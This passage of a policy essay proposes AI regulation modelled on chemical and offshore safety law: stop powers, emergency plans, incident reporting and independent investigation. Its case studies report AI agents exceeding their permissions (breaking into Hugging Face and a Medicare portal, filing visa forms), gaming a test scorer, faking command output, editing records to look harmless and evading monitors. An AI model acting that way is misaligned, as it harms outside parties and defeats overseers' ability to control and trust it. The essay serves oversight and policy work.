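The power needs a regulator that can rule on a halt. The director of Britain's AI Security Institute told MPs that the institute cannot stop a company from releasing a model, even one the institute considers dangerous, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026). Without an authority to decide, the company would either overrule the representative or wait indefinitely. An AI law should therefore set a short deadline for the regulator's decision.

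Secrecy makes the right to information harder to design. British employers can withhold information from representatives if disclosing it would seriously damage the business for reasons other than its effect on health and safety. An AI developer could invoke this exception for almost any report on an unreleased model. However, the exception does not cover documents that the law requires employers to keep, so an AI law could require developers to keep the safety case, test results and alert records. The American confidentiality agreement would then be a better safeguard than withholding them. Norway's *Working Environment Act* (Lovdata, 2005) also allows the government to regulate representatives' duty of secrecy. For reports to the state, LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) argues that secure handling protects trade secrets and makes whistleblowers more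 confident that the government will use their information.

### Exposure and expertise

A platform worker who stops a dangerous job may be saving her own life. That is a large part of why the law gives her the power to stop it, and the Norwegian rule covers only danger to employees. An AI researcher is in no more physical danger from a training run than anyone else, and she may profit from it. If she has $3 million in shares and a delay cuts their value by 2%, stopping the run costs her $60,000.

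The right could also be based on knowledge of the danger, not only exposure to it. Laboratory staff may be the only people who can see the danger, as they were when OpenAI's agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal and the agency running the portal noticed nothing. Industrial law already gives some weight to expertise. The American rule on hazard analysis requires someone who knows the process, and an offshore verifier examines safety-critical equipment without having to work beside it.

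One objection is that expertise does not entitle anyone to decide how much risk the public should accept. I think this is right, and it is a reason to make the stop temporary. The representative would decide only that a regulator needs to review the work before it continues. The objection is much stronger against an indefinite veto, which a representative who opposed frontier AI altogether could use to shut down the company's research.

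Basing the role on expertise also changes whom the representative serves. Offshore representatives speak for colleagues who share the hazard, so it makes sense for those colleagues to elect them. At an AI developer, the voters may hold shares in the company, and the people at risk are mostly outside it. Staff might therefore prefer a candidate who promised not to cause delays before a stock market listing. The law could require candidates to have experience of testing or monitoring models, and reserve some seats for the teams that do this work. It should also extend representatives' power to cover dangers to the public, because otherwise they would have no authority over most of the accidents that matter.

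### Capture and isolation

Elected representatives could still come to see safety problems as their managers do, especially if they depend on those managers for promotion. A company could remove their direct gain from a fast release by exchanging their unsold shares for cash when they take office, but their friendships and hopes for a later job could still influence them.

Managers can exclude a representative who resists by holding the real discussion in another meeting, and colleagues who fear leaks may stop talking to her. A single representative is easy to isolate in this way, so a laboratory needs several. Under the offshore limit of 40 people per constituency, a laboratory with 1,000 research staff would need at least 25. A senior manager would have to chair their committee and hear their objections in person. Government inspectors should also meet the representatives without managers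 present and ask for examples of objections that changed a decision.

Outsiders could help with both problems. The 1977 regulations let safety representatives for members of the actors' and musicians' unions come from outside the employer's staff. An AI law could let employees choose one representative who has no shares in the company and no career to protect there. That person would know less about daily work than the employees, and would need the same access to documents to be of much use.

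## Planning for emergencies and informing the public

A chlorine works has to plan for accidents that its safeguards fail to prevent. Its neighbours learn in advance what to do in an accident, and planners try to keep new houses away from the site. These measures rely on knowing roughly where the gas would go. An AI developer cannot map the area an accident would affect, so it has to find another way to work out whom to warn.

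### Two plans for one chlorine leak

The operator's internal plan and the local authority's external plan both start from the accidents described in the safety report. If one of these is a burst tank with a school two kilometres downwind, a light wind of 3 metres a second will carry the gas to the school in about 11 minutes. That leaves little time to warn the school, so the plan should already include its telephone number.

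The EU's Seveso III directive lists what internal and external emergency plans must contain. The internal plan identifies who can start the emergency procedures and who will deal with the outside authority, and it describes what staff will do in each foreseeable event. The external plan covers how the emergency services receive the first warning, who coordinates them and what the public is told. Both plans take effect when an uncontrolled event could reasonably be expected to lead to a major accident, even if no one has been hurt.

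In Britain, the authority can charge the operator for preparing the external plan and for testing it every three years.

### Distance and advance information

Planning law tries to reduce how many people would need rescuing. Seveso III requires member states to maintain appropriate distances, over the long term, between hazardous sites and places such as homes, public buildings and main roads. HSE typically draws three zones around a British site. Their boundaries are where a person's chance of receiving a "dangerous dose" is 10, 1 and 0.3 in a million a year. Such a dose would severely distress almost everyone and could kill the most vulnerable. HSE would normally advise against a housing estate in the inner zone and against a school in the inner or middle zone. It would usually accept a small factory even close to the site, because healthy adults at work are easier to protect. The local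 council decides whether to allow a new development, and existing houses stay.

People living near an upper-tier site must receive safety information at least every five years, without having to ask for it. Schools, hospitals and neighbouring sites receive it too. It describes the main types of accident, how people will be warned and what they should do. For a toxic gas release, the advice is usually to go indoors, close the windows and wait for instructions.

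### The neighbours of an AI model

The outsiders affected by AI agents in 2026 had little in common except that they were connected to the internet. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

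*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, counts roughly 30 disclosures of unauthorised actions by four developers' agents between July and October. In about half of them, the actions reached an outside party, none of which was training or testing an agent at the time.

A developer can list the kinds of organisation most likely to need a warning, even though it can't predict every specific case, such as a visa office. Maintainers of public software registries can remove a malicious package. Web hosts and cloud companies can close an account, and operators of power or water systems can disconnect equipment. Health agencies need to know early if a model may have helped someone obtain a pathogen.

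A leaflet for these organisations would list a 24-hour phone number for the developer, the signs that an agent is at work, and the records to keep. The TechRadar article advises potential victims to rely on their own logs and to treat an agent's account of itself as an unverified claim. The author's firm sells security services, but the advice is sound because the agent in the UK AI Security Institute's July tests edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

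Most of the public could do very little with such a leaflet. If an AI-driven attack cut off the electricity or started an epidemic, people would need the same advice as in any other power cut or epidemic. The authorities that give this advice therefore need to hear from the developer quickly. The US government's AI Action Plan similarly calls for adding AI to existing emergency doctrine (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Management*, slides for a workshop at NIST, the American standards institute).

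The nearest equivalent of a safety distance is keeping an AI system disconnected from what it could harm. A developer can train a model on machines that cannot reach the internet, which resembles siting the chlorine works far from town. A water company can keep its pump controls off any network that an agent can use, which resembles refusing permission for a school next to the works. A regulator could publish advice like HSE's, for instance telling hospitals that an agent may draft letters but should not change drug doses. But a gas cloud weakens gradually with distance, whereas one forgotten connection can remove the whole separation, so the regulator would need to keep checking for connections.

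### The American practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, three American agencies, NIST, NSA (signals intelligence) and CISA (cybersecurity), published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which is close to a template for an internal plan. It sets out ten voluntary practices for preparing for incidents, detecting them, responding, recovering and reporting. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.

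The guidance covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The definition excludes actions caused by an attacker, such as someone who hides instructions for the agent on a web page. That may help investigators, but an emergency plan should cover both cases, because a water company has to do much the same thing in the first hour whether or not an attacker caused the agent's actions.

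To prepare, developers should write down their responses to defined scenarios and automate them where they can. NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend scoring incidents by severity, running drills, and giving affected outsiders a way to report problems. The later stages, as summarised in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, include shutting down the affected agents automatically, pausing similar ones and revoking any credentials they obtained. Before a restart, the developer should check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. The developer should also notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including those it used only as a route to another target.

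This is a good basis for an internal plan, and a regulator could make much of it compulsory. The TechRadar article objects that it is written for the laboratories and leaves their victims exposed. That fairly describes what is missing, since the United States does not yet seem to have an external plan.

The US government was discussing parts of an emergency plan for AI. After the visa applications became public, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, it assigned a defence official, Emil Michael, to design what the White House called "early warnings and systemized notifications to the government", according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* notes that the meeting did not discuss new laws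 or rules. By 12 November, Michael was reporting progress on national standards for developers. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* adds that the group was looking for ways to let infrastructure companies report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

The group was set up for 120 days, so its term would end in mid-February 2027. An external plan needs a permanent body responsible for it. In the United States, CISA looks like the obvious candidate because it already works with infrastructure operators on cyberattacks.

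### An agent loose on a Sunday night

Suppose an agent escapes from a training environment at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. It publishes a malicious software package, and a contractor that maintains pump controls for several water companies installs it. The times below are suggestions for a plan, and no law sets them.

| Task | Who can do it | Target | Likely cause of delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detect the escape | The developer's monitors, or the registry's maintainers | 30 minutes after the first unauthorised action | The monitors miss it |
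| Stop the agent | The developer's duty officer, or an automatic rule | 1 minute after detection | Nobody awake has the authority |
| Remove the package | The software registry | 1 hour after detection | The warning goes to a general inbox |
| Revoke stolen credentials | Whoever issued them | 1 hour after detection | The developer does not know what the agent took |
| Disconnect the contractor | The water companies | 1 hour after detection | They do not know that they are exposed |
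| Warn other operators | CISA | 2 hours after detection | The developer waits until it has the full story |

The first two targets are close to OpenAI's own figures for issuing alerts and stopping jobs. Calls to outsiders were much slower in 2026. The false tip to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and OpenAI took 84 days to notify the Australian agency whose Medicare portal its agent had entered. The malicious package from Anthropic's tests ran on about 15 systems an hour. At that rate, a package left up for a day would affect about 360 systems.

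Stopping the agent also does not stop the code it has left on other people's machines. Participants in NIST's May workshop warned that isolating a single machine may not contain an agent with access to many tools and services, according to Executive Gov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that they also thought failures could unfold faster than people can respond. The first stop should therefore be automatic, and people should decide when to restart the agent.

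An automatic stop can do harm if it covers too much. The Japanese government's AI Safety Institute warns that companies may suspend whole systems unnecessarily when they can't tell how far an incident has spread. A hospital could lose a tool it relies on because of a training accident on a separate cluster. The plan should list customers who cannot safely lose the model and describe how they would work without it.

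If the agent has copied its own weights to a server elsewhere, most of the table no longer applies because, as with open weights, it may be impossible to switch off every copy. The external plan then has to focus on the targets, by telling infrastructure operators what the model can do, which flaws to fix first and which credentials to replace. The fire service can sound the all-clear within hours of a chlorine release, once the cloud has dispersed, but after a theft of weights nobody may ever be able to declare the emergency over.

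### Testing the telephone numbers

A plan like this is mostly a list of people to call, and such lists go out of date quickly. Some exercises already exist. In-Q-Tel (2026), a technology investor for American intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. *CISA Guidebook Enables Cybersecurity Collaboration in AI Community* (Smith, 2025) reports that CISA's 2025 guidance on sharing information about AI security came out of work that ended in two tabletop exercises. A larger model is the national exercise described in CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After-Action Report* (2024), which simulated attacks on cloud systems that mainly affected the food and agriculture sector.

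A discussion around a table can show that two organisations each expected the other to warn the water companies, but not whether anyone answers the telephone at 2 a.m. A regulator should therefore sometimes ring the numbers without notice and have the developer actually stop a harmless job. Testing every three years would also be too infrequent, because at the pace Epoch AI measured, the most capable model would change about 22 times between tests. Annual tests, with another before a developer first uses a much more capable model, would suit AI better.

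The companies that signed the White House accord agreed in December to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. Those auditors could watch the drills and publish how long each call took.

### A call to Beijing

Some of the people who need to be warned will be abroad. Under Seveso III, a member state must give a neighbouring one enough information to plan for an accident that could cross the border. The nearest equivalent between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, is the channel for AI incidents that the United States announced on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. The two governments also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November.

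If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power network during a test, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. An early call through a direct channel between the two governments could persuade them otherwise, but only if Chinese officials answered it and believed what they were told. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined a call from the US defence secretary. It would help if the two governments agreed in advance which incidents require a call, and practised by calling about a minor one.

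### System cards and the neighbour's leaflet

AI developers publish far more than chemical companies do, but for different readers. Researchers and business customers can learn a lot from a safety framework or from a system card, which can run to more than a hundred pages, but neither document is much help to a software maintainer who discovers that an agent is trying to alter her project. Someone living near a chlorine works gets a page or two that includes instructions for an emergency, and can look up when an inspector last visited.

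The chlorine works' neighbours hear about the hazard while the site is operating, whether or not they buy anything from it. AI developers usually publish a system card only when they release a model, although several of the agents that reached outsiders in 2026 were still in training or testing. California's SB 53 requires summaries of internal risk, but these go to the state and not to the public.

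Developers should therefore add a short public notice that covers internal models as well as released ones. It could state what kinds of outside systems their agents can reach, what those agents have done without permission, how to report an agent, and when an outsider last tested the emergency plan. Developers should also send the notice directly to the organisations on their warning lists.

### Worst cases in a reading room

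The United States has already had to decide how much to tell people living near chemical sites when attackers can read the same information. Under the Clean Air Act, thousands of these sites had to tell the government how far their worst-case release could travel and how many people lived within that distance. The Environmental Protection Agency planned to put the scenarios on the internet in 1999. The FBI and others objected that a searchable national list would help terrorists choose targets, and Congress restricted access.

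Under the rules that followed in 2000, anyone can read paper copies of the scenarios in a federal reading room, for up to ten sites a month anywhere in the country. Readers can take notes but can't make copies. They can also see the scenarios for sites near their home or work, and a company can still publish its own. The compromise makes it hard to compile a target list, but it also makes the information inconvenient for neighbours to get, and few of them will travel to a reading room to learn about a risk they may not know exists.

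With AI, information about a hazard can be enough on its own to cause harm. An attacker who reads a chlorine release scenario learns where to go, but he still has to get to the tank. A detailed account of how users got a model to explain a dangerous experiment could be enough for someone else to repeat it. Future models may also learn from the account, since developers train them on text from the internet. If a developer publishes exactly where it has hidden the decoy files that reveal an escaped agent, a later model may learn to avoid them.

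Secrecy can also do harm, because some readers could remove the danger. People living near a chlorine works cannot repair its tank, but a software maintainer who hears about a flaw can often fix it within days. Security researchers commonly tell the maintainer first and publish the details later, often after 90 days. This works for software flaws because they lose most of their value to an attacker once people install the fix. It doesn't work for dangerous biological methods, which remain dangerous even when they are widely known.

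The American practices call for telling the public about incidents, where appropriate, "as early as feasible", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A law could be more definite by specifying which facts to publish and when. The developer would promptly disclose that an incident had happened, when it began, what kinds of system it affected and what the owners of those systems should do. It would withhold the details of a software flaw until a fix was available, and keep biological methods and the design of its monitors confidential indefinitely.

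Developers will be tempted to withhold embarrassing facts from the public by calling them dangerous. The regulator should see the full version and require the developer to explain how each omitted passage would help an attacker. If a developer took two months to notice an escaped agent, for example, it could not justify omitting the delay, which matters far more to the people the agent reached than to an attacker.

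## Reporting incidents and investigating them independently

Developers may reasonably keep some details from the public, but accident investigators often need those details most. In the United States, chemical companies must give such details to the Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigated the refinery accidents at Anacortes and Richmond. AI has no equivalent body. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI decided what outside investigators could examine.

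### An investigator with no power to fine

Congress created the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) in 1990, and it began work in 1998, according to the board's *Budget Request FY 2027*. It investigates chemical accidents that cause death, serious injury or substantial property damage. It is separate from OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which write and enforce the safety rules, and it cannot issue regulations or impose fines. Its investigators can enter a site, and the board can subpoena documents and witnesses.

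Since 2020, companies have had to tell CSB within eight hours about any release that kills someone, puts someone in hospital or causes at least $1 million of damage. CSB then decides whether to send a team. It publishes the team's findings and makes recommendations to whoever could prevent a recurrence, such as the company, a trade body or a regulator. OSHA and EPA must respond within 180 days to recommendations addressed to them, and CSB keeps a public record of which recommendations recipients have carried out.

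Because the CSB can't punish anyone, people have less reason to hide things from it. The law also bars the use of its conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages. But recipients of its recommendations can ignore them. California tightened its refinery rules in 2017 without adopting the safety cases that CSB staff had urged after the Richmond fire.

CSB is also small and politically vulnerable. It has a few dozen staff, and its five-member board has not been full since 2011, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts*. Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* reports a budget of $14 million for the fiscal year ending in September 2026. In April 2026 the Trump administration proposed closing CSB, its sixth attempt since 2017. Congress had refused the first five, but Safety+Health reports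 that a House subcommittee approved only $8.2 million for the following year. The House had proposed the same amount a year earlier, before Congress settled on $14 million.

The administration argues that CSB duplicates what OSHA and EPA can do, as Control's *Chemical Safety Board faces closure* (2025) reports. Either agency could find out why a pipe burst, but OSHA would have found it hard to conclude, as CSB did, that OSHA's own rules were partly to blame for the weak regulation of refineries. Witnesses also have reason to say little to an investigating regulator that may prosecute. After the Buncefield explosion, Britain dealt with the conflict of interest by appointing a board with an independent chair to supervise the investigation, and by having the investigation cover the regulators' own role.

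Another option is a one-off public inquiry. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people, a judge, Lord Cullen, held an inquiry whose 106 recommendations led to Britain's offshore safety cases. Such an inquiry can have more authority than a small agency. But each inquiry starts from nothing and disbands once it reports, so it can't check whether anyone follows its advice or notice that the next accident resembles the last. A standing body could look for patterns in the unauthorised actions that AI developers disclosed in 2026.

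### Seveso's reporting thresholds

Under the EU's Seveso III directive, a member state must report an accident to the European Commission if it meets any one of a list of criteria, including these:

- A fire, explosion or release involves at least 5% of the upper-tier quantity, which for chlorine is 1.25 tonnes.
- Someone dies, or an injury puts one person outside the site, or six people on it, in hospital for at least 24 hours.
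- People have to leave or stay indoors for more than two hours, and the number of people multiplied by the hours is at least 500.
- The damage comes to at least €2 million on the site or €500,000 outside it.
- The accident affects another country.

An accident that keeps 200 people indoors for three hours scores 600 (people multiplied by hours), so the state must report it even if nobody falls ill. The first criterion depends only on the quantity of dangerous substance involved, so an accident can meet it without harming anyone. Under the directive, states should also report near misses of particular technical interest that fall below every threshold.

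### From the first warning to the public reports

The Hugging Face incident began about two months before anyone outside OpenAI knew of it. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
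| 5 July | OpenAI's security staff respond to an outage that agents had caused, and tests later resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
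| 29 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical account |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff describe the message board at a security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before disclosing it publicly, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, but it did not know whose agent was responsible. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to find out that the agent was its own. It acknowledges that it should have responded faster to the early signs. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board that another team had seen in May.

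### Six days at OpenAI's offices

METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study dangerous behaviour in AI models, investigated at OpenAI's invitation and without payment. Three researchers worked at its offices for six days in total, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The original plan was two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. They could talk to staff and read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' step-by-step reasoning.

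*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists what the researchers' agreement with OpenAI excluded, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. The researchers looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July, so they did not examine the activity in May or the agents' later takeover of part of OpenAI's own network.

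Within these limits, they found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Earlier accounts had suggested one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

METR and Redwood also corrected OpenAI's explanation for the attack. OpenAI had said in July that the agents were looking for the answers to a hacking test. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers within hours of setting up the message board. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to penalise cheating. A company that accepted the first explanation might have concentrated on hiding the answers, which would not have removed the agents' main reason for attacking.

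In *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, Kahn (2026) asks why OpenAI did not stop the tests after staff saw the message board, and why it failed to preserve about 10% of the logs. It is also unclear why many of the agents suddenly stopped in the middle of the attack. METR and Redwood thought OpenAI had probably ended those tests without realising what the agents were doing. If so, it was partly luck that the attack was not larger.

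Some commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* object that an investigation cannot be independent if the company sets its scope, can redact the result and decides whom to invite next time. This objection seems stronger against the choice of questions than against the findings, many of which embarrassed OpenAI. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. But the researchers had agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's managers acted reasonably.

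Voluntary disclosure has a similar weakness. According to The Standard, Reuters reported in September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring and that company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident. It has since published a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour, along with six initial reports, but its own safety teams decide which cases to make public.

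### Why California required no report

California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours (Mayer Brown, 2025). At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports.

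Whether an incident must be reported depends mostly on harm. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, and property damage counts only if it exceeds $1 billion, the law's catastrophic level. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, which counts even without harm unless it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running.

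That reading is debatable, because the agents falsified records of their own actions during a test designed to measure hacking ability, not to elicit deception. But the deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and a developer has considerable room to decide that it doesn't.

A report would not necessarily have informed the public either. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that reports are exempt from the state's public records law, although the state can share them with lawmakers and the federal government. OpenAI now wants California to strengthen its AI law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill introduced in July, has much the same gap because its reporting duty applies only to events outside "red-teaming or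 other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

### What the EU rules left to OpenAI

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. Its voluntary code of practice allows five days for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, and asks the developer to analyse the root causes. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance think tank GovAI, notes that OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the attack. It is less clear whether OpenAI had to, since an internal prototype carried out most of the attack and the Act generally excludes testing before a model reaches the market.

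Kara also points out that the EU rules do not require an outside investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. European officials could therefore receive a prompt, detailed report and still have only the developer's account of what happened.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

Kara proposes seven changes to incident-reporting laws. Each of them corresponds to something that went wrong in the Hugging Face case.

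| Recommendation | What it might have changed |
| --- | --- |
| Make developers report near misses | OpenAI would have reported the unauthorised internet access seen in May |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The attack would have been reportable even though it began in a test |
| Require independent investigation of serious cases | The investigators could have examined May, the safeguards and the managers' decisions |
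| Make agents easier to trace to their developer | Hugging Face might not have waited five days to learn whose agents they were |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Fewer logs would be missing |
| Pilot a safe harbour for candid, early reports | OpenAI would have had less to fear from reporting in May |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | Someone outside OpenAI would know whether its new monitoring works |

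Reporting near misses could have made the biggest difference. If OpenAI's staff saw the internet access by 31 May, a 15-day reporting deadline would have expired on 15 June, almost four weeks before the break-in. A report alone would not have prevented the break-in, but an official who responded by asking whether the company had closed the route to the internet might have brought the two teams together.

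Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI already have an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that details of the agreement's use were unclear, so a regulator could not rely on it.

### Which near misses to report

A near miss is harder to define for an AI agent than for a chemical plant. Hoefer explains that the American practices of October 2026 define a near miss as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. A broad reading could include every blocked attempt to reach the internet, and a regulator receiving thousands of such reports might miss the important one. The Carnegie report that Ziosi co-wrote lists sorting incident reports by urgency among the choices California still has to make.

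Seveso's 5% rule suggests a simpler test. A developer would have to report whenever an agent left the environment it was supposed to stay in, whether or not it did any harm. The developer could count attempts that a safeguard stopped in its regular indicators, and report any that seemed new or alarming through a voluntary channel. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine safety-critical industries, also discusses combining mandatory thresholds with voluntary channels.

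### Candour and legal exposure

A developer that reports a near miss early also creates evidence against itself. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed and what engineers knew is as useful to someone suing the company as it is to people preventing the next incident. After July, California's attorney general and Senator Josh Hawley each investigated OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has also opened an industry-wide inquiry, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In these circumstances, company lawyers will tell staff to write as little as possible.

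American aviation has a safe harbour for pilots who report near misses. They send their reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. If a pilot reports within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Pilots can trust NASA more easily because it does not regulate them.

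An AI developer has more to fear from lawsuits and a falling share price than from a regulator's fine, so waiving the fine alone may not persuade it to report incidents. An AI law could copy the rule that keeps the US Chemical Safety Board's conclusions out of damages claims, while leaving claimants free to obtain the underlying facts and draw their own conclusions. The law could also keep investigators' interviews with the developer's staff from the FTC and prosecutors, who would have to collect their own evidence.

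The protection should be narrow. A developer could avoid a penalty for a near miss if it reported within, say, 72 hours and preserved the logs, but it would stay liable for any harm to outsiders. It would have no protection for an incident it knew about and hid. Under these terms, OpenAI could have reported what its staff saw in May without risking a fine, but would have had no protection over the German wiki. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal from the think tank IAPS, similarly combines safe harbours with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

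### Logs, missing models and no broken part

An AI investigation would be difficult even with legal powers. CSB can cut open a failed pipe, but most of the evidence about an agent is in logs that its developer keeps. If five agents played decisive roles and a tenth of the logs went missing at random, there would be a 41% chance that the record of at least one of those agents was lost. The surviving logs may also be false. In more than 96 of the transcripts that METR and Redwood read, agents had deliberately faked the output of a command. The fakes they saw were easy to spot, and they found no case of an agent successfully altering the original transcripts, but future agents may be better at falsifying records.

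An investigator could check a developer's logs against the victim's. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions during the attack, and OpenAI did not control that record. A law should therefore let the investigating body collect evidence from the victim and the cloud host as well as the developer.

Another difficulty is that three people could not read everything that 1,200 agents wrote, so they used OpenAI's own models for much of the analysis. These models tended to accept the rogue agents' reasoning. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, calls the analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express's *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. An investigating body should use models from several developers and have people check a sample of the results.

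Even with perfect records, an incident may have no single cause to fix. OpenAI identifies four patterns in the agents' behaviour: cheating for reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from one another. It had also run the test without many of its usual safeguards. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Removing those tasks might well have prevented this attack, but a customer could still give a later model a task it cannot solve.

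According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to trace such behaviour to the training that produced it. This usually requires experimenting on the model. METR and Redwood could not run the main model behind the attack, because OpenAI had encrypted it and, by its own account, shut out its own researchers too. Restricting access to a dangerous model is sensible, but the law should require the developer to keep a copy that investigators can test in isolation. If investigators still can't find the cause, they could recommend a result for the developer to achieve instead of a specific fix. For example, the developer might have to show that its next model stops and asks for help when it gets an impossible task in a test it has not seen before.

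Some findings will have to stay secret, such as details of training methods or unpatched software flaws. The CSB's approach suggests investigators should decide what to leave out, after hearing the company's objections. They could put the sensitive parts in a confidential annex for the regulator and, where safe, for other developers.

The choice of investigator also matters. Anthropic has promised to give outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and has named the consultancy Accenture as the first. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture would therefore be investigating a business partner, though it might still do a thorough job.

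A public board could avoid that conflict if it had enough money. METR estimated that the computing for its investigation cost about $400,000 at list prices, and OpenAI covered it. That is almost 3% of CSB's annual budget, for roughly one week of agent activity. Seven large developers could fund a board with a $14 million annual budget by paying $2 million each. A levy fixed in law for several years would also spare the board from asking Congress for its survival every year, as CSB has to.

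## Published proposals and the problem of legislating before a disaster

A legislature would have to pass a law to create an AI investigation board and set the levy that pays for it. Most of the other powers described so far would also need legislation. By December 2026, politicians, companies and campaigners had published several proposals for such a law. The proposals differ most on who could stop a developer and at what point. Chemical and offshore regulators mostly gained that power after disasters, so it is unclear whether an AI regulator could get it before a disaster.

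### Six proposals and who could stop a model

In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its recommendations on 18 November 2026. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a licensing system. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) makes an early case for regulation, drawing on how Britain regulates other important industries.

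The other three plans come from the heads of AI companies. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a federal agency like the one that certifies aircraft in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He extended the plan in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, wants an industry-funded standards body, according to the news site TechCentral. OpenAI called for national and international standards in September in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, and added to this in November in *People must remain in control of the future*.

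| Proposal | Closest model | Who could stop a developer | What they could stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Major-hazard law | A new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute | Training, testing, release and running services |
| Amodei | Aviation, with a later addition from nuclear power | A government agency | Release in the June version, and also training and internal use in November's |
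| Hassabis | Finance | A standards body, once its review became compulsory | Release in the United States |
| ControlAI | Nuclear licensing | The AI Security Institute, turned into a regulator | Training, data centres and applications |
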